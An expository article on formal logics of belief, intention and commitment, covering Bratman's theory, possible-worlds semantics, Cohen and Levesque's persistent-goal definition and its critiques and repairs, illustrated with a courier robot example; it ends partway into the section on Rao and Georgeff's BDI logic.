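# Formal logics of belief, intention, commitment and agency

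## The problem and the logical tools

Logics of belief, intention, commitment and agency are formal languages for describing what an agent believes, what it wants, what it has decided to do and what it can bring about. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program. Philosophers and computer scientists developed most of these logics from the late 1980s onwards, though logics of knowledge and of action are older. They added operators to modal logic (the logic of necessity and possibility) and temporal logic (the logic of earlier and later). An operator turns one sentence into another. If p stands for "the door is open", then BEL p means "the agent believes that the door is open", GOAL p means "the agent has the goal that the door be open", and INTEND p means "the agent intends that the door be open".

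The interesting questions are about how these operators fit together. Can an agent intend what it believes to be impossible? If it intends an end, must it intend the means? When may it give up an intention? In a logic, the answers are formulas, which leave less room for vagueness than ordinary prose. Other people can also derive consequences from a formula that its inventor did not want.

Such a formula can serve as a claim about rational action or as a requirement on a machine. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), a founding paper of the field, claimed both uses for their principles, which they said "provide specifications for artificial agents, and approximate a theory of human action". A theory of rational action is doubtful if sensible people regularly violate it, whereas a specification is flawed if no program can meet it, or if a program can meet it and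 still behave absurdly. A program can also meet a specification without containing any logic. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, a master's thesis in computer science, emphasizes that Cohen and Levesque were specifying a design and did not expect agents to reason in the logic about their own minds. Creel concludes that nobody need worry whether the logic fits human beings, but this is too lenient, because Cohen and Levesque meant their theory to apply to humans too.

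### Bratman's theory of intention

Most logics of intention start from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, above all his book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Bratman was arguing against the desire-belief model of action, which holds that to act intentionally is just to act in the right relation to a desire and a belief. For example, a person who raises an arm to hail a cab wants a cab and believes that raising the arm will signal for one. On this model, an intention to fly home on Sunday would also be some compound of desires and beliefs.

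Bratman begins instead with intentions for the future and asks why people form them, rather than deciding what to do when the time comes. He gives two answers in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), a later summary of the book. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they must act, so it helps to settle some things beforehand. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan to fly to San Francisco on Sunday evening serves both purposes. The plan is partial, meaning that it leaves most details open, such as when to leave the hotel, and the agent fills them in as the time approaches.

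In the version of the theory that logicians took over, intentions play three roles in this process. First, they pose problems for the agent to solve by means-end reasoning. Having decided to fly, Bratman must work out how to get to the airport. Second, they filter options. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he has already arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he does not consider the limousine. His desires and beliefs decide between a cab and a bus, on speed, convenience and cost, within the limits set by his earlier intentions. Third, intentions prompt the agent to track whether its actions are succeeding. If the cab fails to turn up, a person who intends to catch the flight notices and tries something else.

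Bratman's list of roles varies between works. His 1992 summary gives only two roles in reasoning, posing problems and filtering options, and adds that intentions normally control conduct when the time comes. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) gives influence on belief as the third role. For example, someone who plans to attend a meeting can base further plans on the assumption that she will be there. In *Rational Planning Agency* (Bratman, 2017), the third role is guiding action, which is the closest of these to tracking success. The variation matters a little because a logic that captures "Bratman's three roles" captures one selection from a richer theory.

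None of this would work if the agent kept reopening its plans, so intentions are stable, meaning that by default the agent does not reconsider them. In Bratman's example, a man has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them. He might choose the concert if he thought it all through again, but that takes time and effort, and other plans may already depend on the theatre. So it can be reasonable to act on an intention that one would have dropped after reconsidering. Since nobody can deliberate every time about whether to deliberate, people rely on habits of reconsideration, which Bratman counts as reasonable when they serve the person's rational desires well enough in the long run. However, an agent that comes to believe the action is impossible must reconsider at once.

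Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design for a machine. A compatibility filter compares each new option with the agent's existing plans and passes compatible options on to deliberation. A filter override also lets through incompatible options that meet conditions the designer set in advance, such as a serious threat or an unusually good opportunity. If the override is too sensitive, plans no longer save the agent any deliberation, but if it is not sensitive enough, the agent sticks to its plans even when circumstances change. How to set it is still unsettled, and the philosopher Fabrizio Cariani argued in 2024 that policies of reconsideration for artificial agents urgently need theoretical work.

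Bratman also holds that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. His clearest evidence is that rationality requires different things of intentions and desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) notes that he can rationally want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today while knowing that he cannot do both, but that it would be irrational to *intend* both with that knowledge. A person can also settle on one of two options that his desires and beliefs make equally attractive, and those desires and beliefs alone do not explain what has changed once he has settled.

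This is good evidence that intentions play a distinct role, but weaker evidence that no combination of desires and beliefs could play it. Bratman calls his 1984 argument against the desire-belief model "only indirect". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), some philosophers still defend reducing intentions to desires and beliefs, and others deny that there are separate requirements of consistency on intentions. The entry also presents a dilemma for Bratman. Suppose that sticking to plans is useful as a general practice. If that gives the agent a reason to stick to each particular plan, then even a foolish decision gives the agent a reason to carry it out. If it does not, the agent has good grounds for a habit that will sometimes make it act irrationally. In later work Bratman replied in part by reading the requirements as bans on combinations of attitudes.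 On this reading, it is irrational to intend an end, believe that some means is necessary, and not intend the means, but the agent can avoid the irrationality by giving up the end. Philosophers disagree about whether this answers the dilemma.

Logicians also disagree about whether intention can be reduced to other attitudes. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief and goal, whereas Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, give it equal status with the other attitudes. Both pairs had to supply a formal semantics, an exact account of when a sentence about intention is true, because Bratman had not given one. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, therefore describe his theory as semi-formal, since it isolates the basic concepts and relates them to one another but has no such semantics.

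### A courier and a gatekeeper

We can illustrate the logical tools with a courier robot that must bring a parcel to room B through either a left or a right corridor. A gatekeeper robot chooses exactly one corridor to keep closed. The courier reaches room B if it enters the open corridor, but if it enters the closed one, it gets stuck and the parcel never arrives.

Four basic sentences are enough to describe this. *Leftopen* means that the left corridor is open, *rightopen* means that the right corridor is open, *delivered* means that the parcel is in room B, and *stuck* means that the courier is stuck. We build longer sentences from these with the usual symbols ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then").

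### Possible worlds and belief

Jaakko Hintikka used possible worlds to analyse knowledge, and Saul Kripke supplied the general framework that later authors applied to belief, goals and intentions. A model has a set W of worlds, a relation R between worlds for each attitude, and a valuation V that fixes which basic sentences are true in which world. A world is simply one complete way things could be, as far as the chosen sentences can describe it. The belief relation leads from a world w to the worlds that are compatible with what the agent believes in w. The central definition is then:

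BEL p is true at w if and only if p is true at every world u such that w R u.

Read aloud: the agent believes p when p holds in every world that its belief relation reaches.

Two worlds are enough to model the courier's beliefs. In world 1 the left corridor is open and the right one is closed, and in world 2 the reverse is true. The courier knows the gatekeeper's rule but has not looked, so the belief relation leads from each world to both. BEL(leftopen ∨ rightopen) is true at world 1 because the disjunction holds in both worlds: *leftopen* is true in world 1 and *rightopen* is true in world 2. BEL leftopen is false at world 1, even though the left corridor is open there, because *leftopen* is false in world 2. BEL rightopen is also false at world 1, because *rightopen* is false in world 1 itself. The courier therefore believes that one of the corridors is open but has no belief about which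 one.

Different conditions on the relation R give different principles of belief, five of which have standard names. In the table, KNOW is the corresponding operator for knowledge.

| Axiom | Formula | Read aloud | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | BEL(p → q) → (BEL p → BEL q) | If the agent believes that p implies q, and believes p, it believes q. | None |
| D | BEL p → ¬BEL ¬p | An agent that believes p does not also believe not-p. | Serial: every world reaches some world |
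| T | KNOW p → p | What the agent knows is true. | Reflexive: every world reaches itself |
| 4 | BEL p → BEL BEL p | An agent that believes p believes that it believes p. | Transitive: whatever is two steps away is also one step away |
| 5 | ¬BEL p → BEL ¬BEL p | An agent that does not believe p believes that it does not. | Euclidean: any two worlds reached from the same world reach each other |

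Axiom 4 shows how such a match works. Suppose that R is transitive and BEL p is true at w. Any world two steps from w is then also one step from w, so p is true there. Hence BEL p is true at every world one step from w, which means that BEL BEL p is true at w.

The standard logic of belief, KD45, is named after its axioms K, D, 4 and 5. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, has axioms K, T and 5, from which D and 4 follow. If every world reaches itself and R is Euclidean, then R is also symmetric, because whenever w reaches u, w also reaches itself, so u reaches w. Such a relation sorts the worlds into groups, and the agent cannot tell apart the worlds within a group. S5 fits a robot that "knows" a statement when its sensor readings rule out the statement being false. It fits people less well, since someone firmly convinced of a falsehood does not know it, and by axiom 5 he would have to know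 that he does not know it.

The two systems differ in T. If the courier's belief relation changes so that both worlds reach only world 2, it is still serial, transitive and Euclidean, so all of KD45 still holds. But at world 1 the courier now believes that the right corridor is open when it is closed. T fails there because world 1 does not reach itself, and a courier that acts on this belief will get stuck.

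Possible-worlds semantics has a well-known problem called logical omniscience. A logical truth is true at every world of every model, including all the worlds that R reaches, so the agent believes it, however long its proof. By K, the agent also believes everything that follows from its beliefs. A courier that believes the rules of chess would therefore believe whatever they imply about best play. This fits poorly with Bratman's case for plans, which rests on the fact that agents cannot work everything out in time. One can reply that BEL describes the information an agent has, rather than what it has managed to compute. That may be enough for a designer who wants to check whether a robot has sufficient information for its task. As an account of limited reasoners, however, the semantics remains a large idealisation. Giving INTEND the same semantics similarly produces the side-effect problem,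 in which an agent intends everything it believes will follow from what it intends.

### Time and action

Two static worlds can represent what an agent believes, but not the movement of a parcel. The logics borrow temporal logic from computer science to represent change over time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009), Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic in 1977 for programs that run indefinitely and keep reacting to input, so that asking for their final result makes little sense.

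In linear time a world has a single future, a sequence of states one after another. Four operators describe it:

- X p, "next p": p is true in the next state.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state.
- G p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or later, and p is true in every state before that.

If *carrying* means that the courier has the parcel, then *carrying* U *delivered* means that the courier carries the parcel until it is delivered. This version of "until" requires the delivery to happen, so the formula is false if the courier carries the parcel forever. Much of the formal work on commitment depends on this operator, since an agent keeps a commitment until a certain condition is met.

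Branching time allows a moment to have several possible futures. Each complete course of events is a history, and two further signs, A and E, mean "in all histories" and "in at least one history". If the courier is at the fork in world 1 and free to go either way, EF delivered is true because the parcel arrives in one history, and AF delivered is false because the courier turns right in another. In linear time these two histories would have to be separate worlds, and the model would need another way to distinguish what the courier can choose from what it merely does not know. Creel considers neither approach better in general, because branching time suits processes with several possible outcomes and has links to game trees, while linear time is simpler.

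Dynamic logic names actions in its formulas, which temporal logic does not have to do. It too began as a tool for checking programs. In the 1960s Tony Hoare wrote {P} S {Q} for "if P holds before program S runs, Q holds when it has finished". Vaughan Pratt and David Harel generalised this to the formula P → [S]Q, in which [S] is a modal operator like BEL. Its relation links each state to the states in which a run of S can end. For any action a, [a]p means that p holds after every way of doing a. Formulas such as *leftopen* → [goleft] *delivered* and ¬*leftopen* → [goleft] *stuck* then describe the courier's situation.

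The formula [goleft]p can be true even when the courier cannot go left. If its wheels are locked, for example, there is no state in which the action ends, so [goleft]p is true for every p. To express that the action is possible, one needs the companion formula ⟨goleft⟩p, which means that there is a way of going left after which p holds. Both formulas can be true whether or not the courier ever goes left. In their reconstruction of Cohen and Levesque, Meyer and colleagues therefore distinguish an operator for what an action could lead to from one for an action that is about to happen. A logic with only the first kind of operator could not fully represent intention, because an intention concerns what the agent is going to do.

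One formula can now combine belief and action. At world 1, BEL([goleft] delivered ∨ [goright] delivered) is true, which means the courier believes that one of the two moves will work. But BEL [goleft] delivered and BEL [goright] delivered are both false, so there is no particular move that it believes will work.

### Satisfiability, model checking and proof

Once the language is fixed, there are two quite different things to ask about a formula. A formula is satisfiable if some model makes it true at some world. This is the question to ask of a specification, because no agent whatever can meet an unsatisfiable one. Suppose a careless designer requires

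BEL leftopen ∧ BEL rightopen ∧ BEL ¬(leftopen ∧ rightopen).

No KD45 model makes this formula true. Under axiom D, the belief relation reaches at least one world from every world, and in the world it reaches, both corridors would have to be open and not both open. Without D, the formula is satisfiable, because it is true at a world from which the relation reaches nothing and where the agent therefore believes everything. A formula is valid in a class of models if it is true at every world of every model in the class, or equivalently, if its negation is not satisfiable in that class.

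Model checking tests whether a formula is true in one given model. The calculation of BEL(leftopen ∨ rightopen) at world 1 was model checking done by hand. Engineers apply the method to a model of a system they have built or plan to build. It often takes much less computation than testing satisfiability. For CTL, a widely used branching-time logic, model checking takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, whereas testing satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case. However, somebody has to supply the model, and models of real systems can be enormous. For an agent with beliefs and intentions, it is also unclear where the model should come from, since the agent's program does not list the worlds the agent considers possible.

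The remaining tool is proof. Logicians write ⊢ p for "p is provable from the axioms" and ⊨ p for "p is valid", meaning true in every model of the class being considered. An axiom system is sound if every provable formula is valid, and complete if every valid formula is provable. The axioms of KD45, with the usual rules of inference, are sound and complete for models whose belief relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. Completeness is usually harder to prove than soundness, and it does not carry over automatically when logicians combine systems. An axiom that ties intention to belief rules out some of the models that the separate logics allowed, so logicians must then show that the enlarged set of axioms proves every formula that is valid in the remaining models.

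## Intention as a persistent goal (from 1987)

In *Intention = Choice + Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1987) defined intention in terms of simpler concepts, and they developed the definition at length in a 1990 journal article. Roughly, an agent intends something if it has chosen that the thing will happen, will give up this choice only on certain grounds, and has chosen to bring the thing about knowingly, by its own action.

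### Chosen worlds

The theory has four primitive operators. BEL and GOAL describe an agent's beliefs and goals, HAPPENS(a) means that action a happens next, and DONE(a) means that a has just happened. A semicolon joins actions into a sequence, so HAPPENS(a; b) means that a happens next, followed immediately by b. A question mark turns a sentence into a test, which takes no time and succeeds only if the sentence is true. HAPPENS(a; p?) therefore means that a happens next and p is true when a ends.

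Time is linear, so a world is one complete sequence of events. Belief satisfies the KD45 axioms. The goal relation identifies the worlds the agent has chosen, and GOAL p is true when p holds in all of them. There is always at least one chosen world. Every chosen world must be compatible with the agent's beliefs, a condition Cohen and Levesque call realism.

Under realism, an agent chooses only among the worlds it believes possible. If p holds in all of those worlds, it also holds in every chosen world, so BEL p implies GOAL p. The courier believes that one of the corridors is closed, and therefore has the "goal" that one of them is closed. GOAL p means only that p holds in every chosen world, so this result sounds absurd only if a goal is taken to be something the agent wants. Meyer and colleagues accordingly rename the operator "preference", while Creel and his co-authors call it "choose"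 in a 2007 paper. The courier can still aim at change. It has the goal that the parcel is not in room B now, because it believes this, and also the goal that the parcel will be there later.

GOAL alone is an inadequate account of intention, because an agent that has the goal p and believes that p implies q automatically has the goal q. The rest of the theory consists of conditions that narrow GOAL down.

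### From goal to persistent goal

The first condition is that the goal lies in the future. Let LATER p stand for ¬p ∧ F p, meaning that p is false now but will be true at some point. Then p is an achievement goal if the agent believes that p is false and has chosen that it will become true:

A-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p.

This removes the closed corridor from the courier's goals, because the corridor is already closed. It does not remove future events that the courier merely expects. If the courier believes that the lights are on and will go off at midnight, by realism it has the achievement goal that they go off.

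To express commitment, Cohen and Levesque add a condition about when the goal may end. BEFORE(q, r) means that if r ever becomes true, q becomes true by then at the latest. A persistent goal is

P-GOAL p = GOAL(LATER p) ∧ BEL ¬p ∧ BEFORE(BEL p ∨ BEL G ¬p, ¬GOAL(LATER p)).

In words, the formula means that the agent has the achievement goal p and will not give it up before believing either that p is true or that p will never be true. The "always" operator G is needed because the agent believes ¬p from the start. If BEL ¬p were enough to release the agent, it could drop the goal at once, and the definition would commit it to nothing.

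The BEFORE clause allows the agent to drop its goal once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, and realism requires it to do so. Suppose the courier comes to believe that the parcel is in room B. By realism, it then has the goal that the parcel is there now, whereas GOAL(LATER delivered) implies the goal that the parcel is not there now. Goals must be consistent, so the courier must drop GOAL(LATER delivered). The same argument applies if the courier believes that the parcel will never arrive.

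These two grounds are too few for most ordinary goals, which people adopt for the sake of something else. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who has forgotten his key and plans to climb the wall of his dormitory, until another student opens the door. He hasn't climbed the wall and still could, but he no longer has a reason to. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a persistent goal relative to a reason q, which adds BEL ¬q to the grounds for dropping p. The strength of the commitment then depends on q. A courier whose reason is "someone in room B wants the parcel" is fairly steadfast, but one whose reason is "nothing better has come up" is hardly committed at all. Meyer and colleagues find it hard to prove anything general about relativized goals because the definition does not limit what q may be.

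The courier can illustrate all three grounds. Its reason for the delivery is that someone in room B wants the parcel.

| Moment | The parcel arrives | The courier gets stuck | The reason goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The courier takes the parcel and adopts the goal. | The same | The same |
| 1 | It reaches the fork. | The same | The same |
| 2 | It enters the left corridor, which is open. | It enters the left corridor, which is closed, and gets stuck without noticing. | It enters the left corridor, which is open. |
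| 3 | It is halfway along and keeps the goal. | Delivery is now impossible, but the courier does not believe this and keeps the goal. | It learns that nobody in room B wants the parcel. It may now drop the goal. |
| 4 | It believes *delivered* and drops the goal. | It believes G ¬*delivered* and drops the goal. | It turns back. |

In the middle case the courier stays committed for a while to something impossible, because the definition depends only on what the courier believes. In the last case the definition allows it either to turn back or to carry on, since the goal is still consistent with its beliefs even though the reason for it is gone. If the goal were not relativized to that reason, the courier would have to keep trying to deliver a parcel that nobody wants.

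Another courier could be in exactly the same state at moment 0 but lose interest at moment 2, without any of the three beliefs. By the definition, it never had a persistent goal. Whether an agent is committed now thus depends on what it will do later, and Creel notes that an agent can therefore be wrong about its own commitments. Meyer and colleagues propose extra axioms under which an agent always knows its present goals, and state that it then also knows its persistent goals and intentions. That does not seem to follow, because an agent can know its present goals and still be mistaken about how long it will keep them.

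### Intending an action and intending a state

Intention is a persistent goal with a particular kind of content. For an action a, the definition is

INTEND a = P-GOAL DONE((BEL HAPPENS a)?; a).

An agent that intends to do an action a is committed to having just done a, and to having believed immediately beforehand that it was about to do a. Without the belief condition, a courier that intends to go left would fulfil its intention if its brakes failed and it rolled into the left corridor. Cohen and Levesque also assume that an agent has a definite opinion about each single step it might take next, so the courier at the fork either believes that it is about to turn left or believes that it is not. They do not assume this for longer sequences of actions.

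When the agent intends a state p, it may not yet know which actions will produce it, and the definition is correspondingly longer:

INTEND p = P-GOAL ∃e DONE([BEL ∃e′ HAPPENS(e′; p?) ∧ ¬GOAL ¬HAPPENS(e; p?)]?; e; p?).

Here e and e′ stand for sequences of the agent's own actions. The agent is committed to having done some sequence e that ended with p true. Before it started, it must have believed that some sequence e′ would lead to p, and its choices must not have ruled out that e would do so. The agent need not have settled on e in every detail, so the courier can set off believing that it will get the parcel there somehow.

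The condition on choices deals with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to kill his uncle and drives to the uncle's house. The thought of the killing agitates him so much that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He believed that he would bring about his uncle's death, and he did, but surely not in the way he intended. The definition correctly excludes this case, because the uncle does not die in this accident in any of the man's chosen worlds.

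### The seven tests

Cohen and Levesque set seven tests for a theory of intention, of which the first three are Bratman's roles.

1. *Intentions pose problems for the agent to solve.* The courier cannot fulfil its intention to have the parcel in room B unless it first believes that some sequence of its own actions will get it there. It stays committed in the meantime, so it has to find one.
2. *Intentions rule out other intentions.* Suppose the agent intends b and always believes that doing a would prevent b for good. It cannot then intend the sequence a; b. Every chosen world would have to contain a followed by b, and by realism the agent would have to believe such a world possible.
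3. *Agents track whether their attempts succeed.* If the agent notices that an attempt has failed but still thinks success possible, it has no ground for dropping the goal. The commitment survives and the agent can try again.
4. *The agent believes that the intended action is possible.* The action occurs in every chosen world, there is at least one such world, and the agent believes it possible.
5. *The agent does not believe that it will never do the action.* The same argument shows this. In the logic, believing something possible is simply not believing that it is false, so this test adds little to the previous one.
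6. *Under certain circumstances, the agent believes that it will do the action.* Intending is not enough for this, since the agent may believe worlds possible that it has not chosen. But Cohen and Levesque prove that persistence leads to success under certain conditions, and an agent that believes it meets those conditions also believes that it will succeed.
7. *The agent need not intend all the side effects it expects.* Persistent goals do not extend to everything the agent believes will follow from them, so a patient can intend to go to the dentist without intending the pain. Creel and his co-authors concede that this result holds "for the wrong reasons".

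The theory passes the tests, though some only weakly. For problem-solving and tracking, the logic establishes only that the agent stays committed. An agent that satisfies the definition might keep its goal without doing anything about it, whereas Bratman's agent looks for a means and tries again after a failure.

### When persistence leads to success

The theorem behind the sixth test has three conditions. The agent has the persistent goal p. It is always "competent" about p, meaning that it never believes p when p is false. Before dropping the goal, it does not come to believe that p will never be true. If all three hold, p eventually becomes true.

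The proof also relies on a general assumption that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops the goal. By the definition of a persistent goal, it must by then believe either that p is true or that p will never be true. The third condition rules out the second belief, so the agent believes p, and because it is competent, p is true.

The proof does not refer to any action. The computer scientist Munindar Singh criticized the theorem in *A Critical Examination of the Cohen-Levesque Theory of Intentions* (1992), which Creel quotes at length. Singh supposes he has the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. He can have this goal, never believe that Kohl will fail to get there, and never be wrong about whether Kohl is there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will eventually reach the summit, even if neither of them tries and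 Kohl does not know about the goal. Singh says this happens because the theory does not prevent the agent from procrastinating or guarantee that an action will succeed if the agent attempts it often enough.

Reading the theorem in the other direction removes the appearance of magic, because nobody then has any power over Kohl. If Kohl never climbs Everest, then either Singh will at some point believe that Kohl never will, or Singh will drop the goal for some other reason and so never had a *persistent* goal. The result is still wrong, because a patient person could hope for something all his life, never get evidence that it is impossible, and never see it happen. The assumption that all goals end rules out this case.

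In *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, Singh calls for a theory that relates commitment to the rationality of limited agents, and finds the existing one inadequate. The definition of a persistent goal does leave out much of what makes commitment rational for such agents. Bratman's agents may reconsider when the stakes are high or a very good opportunity turns up, but Cohen and Levesque's agents can do so only if someone has written that exception into the reason q.

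### Two things an agent cannot do

Singh's other two counterexamples concern the definition of intending an action. One shows that, under this definition, an agent cannot intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Suppose the courier has arrived at room B, has just knowingly rung the bell, and knows that it has done so. Let R abbreviate DONE((BEL HAPPENS ring)?; ring).

1. The courier believes R, since it has just rung the bell knowingly and is aware of it.
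2. To intend to ring again, it needs the persistent goal R, and a persistent goal R includes BEL ¬R.
3. BEL R and BEL ¬R cannot both be true, by axiom D.

So the courier cannot intend to ring again straight away. It can once something else has happened, because DONE covers only what has *just* happened. This is still a problem for tasks that repeat an action without a break, such as knocking three times or chopping down a tree.

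Singh used the same point against Cohen and Levesque's claim that an agent who intends a; b also intends a. Creel illustrates the point with a climber who jumps for a ledge, misses, and lands back on the ground. She has just jumped, so she cannot intend to jump, but she can intend the sequence of jumping and grabbing the ledge because she did not complete it.

Singh's remaining example is a waiter in a cafeteria who has one order for coffee and one for tea. For each order, he must pick up a cup, pour the drink and take it to the table. He picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, perhaps because he does not know which pot is ready. This is a sensible way to work, but under the definition he must believe, before he starts, that he is about to perform the whole sequence. When he picks up the cup, he does not believe this about either the coffee sequence or the tea sequence. So if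 he then serves coffee, he has not done what he intended under the definition.

Singh concludes that the theory does not let agents work this way. Creel replies that the waiter can still *have* both intentions, because he can have the goal of performing each sequence later with the right belief at the start. This is correct, but it makes matters worse in one respect, because the waiter is still committed to serving the coffee after he has served it and would have to bring the customer a second cup.

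### The repair of 2007 and its price

Creel, Christopher Menzel and Thomas Ioerger published a repair in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, which has the same title as Creel's thesis. They distinguish weak intentions, for future action, from strong intentions, for the moment of acting. An agent weakly intends an action if it has a persistent goal of having done the action with a certain outcome. It strongly intends the action if it also believes that it is about to do it and that the outcome will follow. The same distinction applies to intending a state.

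This solves the waiter's problem. He weakly intends to serve both drinks, and when he chooses a pot he forms a strong intention to serve that drink. The weak intention does not require him to have a belief about the whole sequence beforehand, so the coffee he serves counts.

Creel and his co-authors explain repeated actions by their outcomes. A lumberjack wants each stroke to deepen the cut, and someone who rings an alarm twice wants the second ring to warn whoever is within earshot by then. An agent can therefore intend the same action again, provided that it expects a new result. They conclude that agents should not intend actions for their own sake. This suits a planning program, in which every step serves a purpose, better than it suits people, who sometimes dance only because they want to dance.

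The idea is reasonable, but the formal definition does not capture it. The language cannot quantify over sentences, so the paper represents an outcome as a set of worlds. Since a world is a complete course of events, it belongs to such a set at all times or at none. As a result, a lumberjack who has just chopped and knows it cannot have the persistent goal of having chopped with outcome s. To have that goal, he must believe that he has not just chopped with outcome s. Since he knows that he has just chopped, he must believe that his world is outside s. But in every chosen world he will later chop with outcome s, so every chosen world is in s. By realism he believes those worlds possible, which leads to a contradiction, as also happens in the original theory. Using sets of moments in worlds instead of sets of worlds would avoid it.

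To deal with the Everest example, the repair adds an assumption called "no infinite deferral". If an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible before dropping it, then at some point the agent strongly intends it. Kohl still reaches the summit under Singh's conditions, but Singh must at some point have believed that he was about to get Kohl there, so the agent can no longer just wait. However, the assumption is too strong. Suppose another robot delivers the parcel while our courier is still working out a route. The courier never thought delivery impossible, and it drops its goal because it believes the parcel has been delivered. The assumption still requires the courier to strongly intend to deliver the parcel at some point, although it never had a plan.

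The two new kinds of intention have drawbacks too. An agent can fulfil a weak intention by accident, as Creel and his co-authors acknowledge. Chisholm's nephew fulfils his weak intention when he runs over his uncle, and only his lack of a strong intention distinguishes this from the murder he planned. A strong intention requires the agent to be certain that its plan will work. A courier that enters the left corridor without knowing whether it is open does not believe that it will reach room B, so it has no strong intention to deliver the parcel, even though it is on its way to do so.

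### Changing the ingredients

Other authors kept the general construction and changed one ingredient at a time. Meyer and colleagues describe a variant by Sadek, who weakens realism by requiring only that at least one of the chosen worlds, rather than all of them, be one the agent believes possible. BEL p then no longer implies GOAL p, so the courier no longer has the goal that a corridor is closed. An agent that believes p still cannot have the goal ¬p, which preserves much of what realism did in the original theory. The agent must still drop a goal that it believes achieved or impossible, and it cannot intend what it believes will never happen. Sadek's condition therefore seems preferable, unless one wants GOAL to describe complete courses of events that the agent expects it might live through.

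In 2004 Herzig and Longin, in *C&L intention revisited*, recast the theory in a simpler propositional logic with a complete set of axioms, and also changed the definition of an achievement goal. Their agent has the goal p if it does not believe p now and has chosen that it will *believe* p later:

A-GOAL p = GOAL F BEL p ∧ ¬BEL p.

They argue that an agent should be able to finish with an intention at some stage, and that it can do so only when it believes it has succeeded. Suppose a general sends a message and expects never to find out whether it arrives. The original definition allows him to have the message's arrival as an achievement goal, but the new one does not. The new definition also lets an agent keep a goal when it is unsure whether it has succeeded, since the agent no longer has to believe that p is false.

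In their course slides *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) derive from this change that having the goal p is equivalent to having the goal of believing p. A courier that wants the parcel to arrive would then have the same goal as one that wants its sensor to report an arrival. A parent could not have the goal that his children thrive after his death unless he expected to hear about it. This may be acceptable for a robot that needs a stopping rule, but the new definition is a less convincing account of what people aim at than the one it replaces.

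Sadek and his co-author Bretier find the link between intention and action too tight, because an agent may intend a result that someone else will complete. In their version, the agent's action only has to start a course of events that leads to p, so the courier can intend the delivery and hand the parcel to a colleague. They also consider a stronger version, in which the agent is committed to every action it believes would lead to p. Herzig and Longin object that such an agent would have to use illegal and ruinously expensive means. For example, someone who intends to spend a weekend in Paris might have to steal a car during a train strike.

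Herzig and Lorini point out that the link is too loose in one respect. Suppose a man always eats breakfast just before sunrise. In the worlds he has chosen, the sun comes up right after he acts, so a simplified form of the original definition implies that he intends the sunrise. The problem comes from the achievement goal, which does not distinguish what an agent pursues from what it expects. Herzig and Lorini exclude the sunrise by adding the condition that the agent believes the others, including nature, will not bring about p without it.

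They also derive persistence from axioms about how beliefs and choices change when an event occurs, instead of writing it into the definition of a goal. After an event, the agent moves each chosen world forward past that event and keeps the result. From this they prove that an achievement goal survives every event that the agent's choices had left open, unless the agent comes to believe that it has achieved the goal. They no longer need the unspecified reason q. The proof assumes that every event is public and that the agent learns only that it happened. These are strong assumptions for a courier, who cannot see what happens behind closed doors. When an event surprises the agent, the agent has to revise its beliefs or goals, and these axioms do not determine how.

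### Bratman's objection to the reduction

Meyer and colleagues call it surprising that Cohen and Levesque reduced intention at all, since Bratman's theory, which they were formalizing, treats intention as a distinct attitude. But Bratman objected to reducing intention to desires and beliefs, and GOAL is not desire. Cohen and Levesque require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, so Bratman's conflicting desires about basketball and his paper could not both be goals. His best evidence against the desire-belief model therefore does not count against their theory, which builds part of what is special about intention into the primitive GOAL operator.

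The reduction is weaker where it concerns commitment. Bratman holds that a person who has settled on a plan is in a particular state now, and is open to criticism if she abandons the plan for no reason. For Cohen and Levesque, a commitment is partly a fact about the future, that the agent will not drop the goal too early. If the agent does drop it too early, it never had the intention, so their theory cannot describe an agent that has a commitment and breaks it. This is a serious gap in a theory of human action, since people often break commitments. It is also a problem for a designer who wants to say that a faulty courier intended to deliver the parcel and then failed to stick to that intention. Persistence in the style of Herzig and Lorini partly solves the problem, because it treats the goal as a present state and uses an axiom to govern what should become of it.

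## Belief, desire and intention in branching time (from 1991)

In their 1991 paper, Rao and Georgeff treat intention as primitive. This lets them describe an agent that has a commitment and then breaks it, which Cohen and Levesque could not do. INTEND has its own accessibility relation, like BEL and GOAL, so whether the courier intends the delivery depends only on its present state. Separate axioms for different types of agent specify how long it should keep the intention. A courier that drops the delivery for no reason violates such an axiom, but it did have the intention.

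They also modeled each world as a tree with a single past and a branching future, whereas a world in Cohen and Levesque's models is a single course of events. The branches within a tree represent the courier's options, and the differences between trees represent what it does not know.

### Worlds as trees

The trees are closely related to the decision trees of decision theory, which have choice nodes, where the agent picks a branch, and chance nodes, where the environment does. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff show how to turn a decision tree into possible worlds. They remove the chance nodes one at a time, making a copy of the tree for each outcome with that outcome fixed, until every copy contains only choice nodes. This assigns probabilities to whole trees and payoffs to paths through them. The belief relation represents the probabilities, the desire relation represents the payoffs,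 and the intention relation picks out the paths that the agent selects by deliberation. Rao and Georgeff then replace the numbers with yes-or-no values, so that an agent either believes something or does not.

The courier faces one chance node (which corridor the gatekeeper closed) and one choice node (which way to turn), so there are two belief trees. The goal trees contain only the branches the courier wants.

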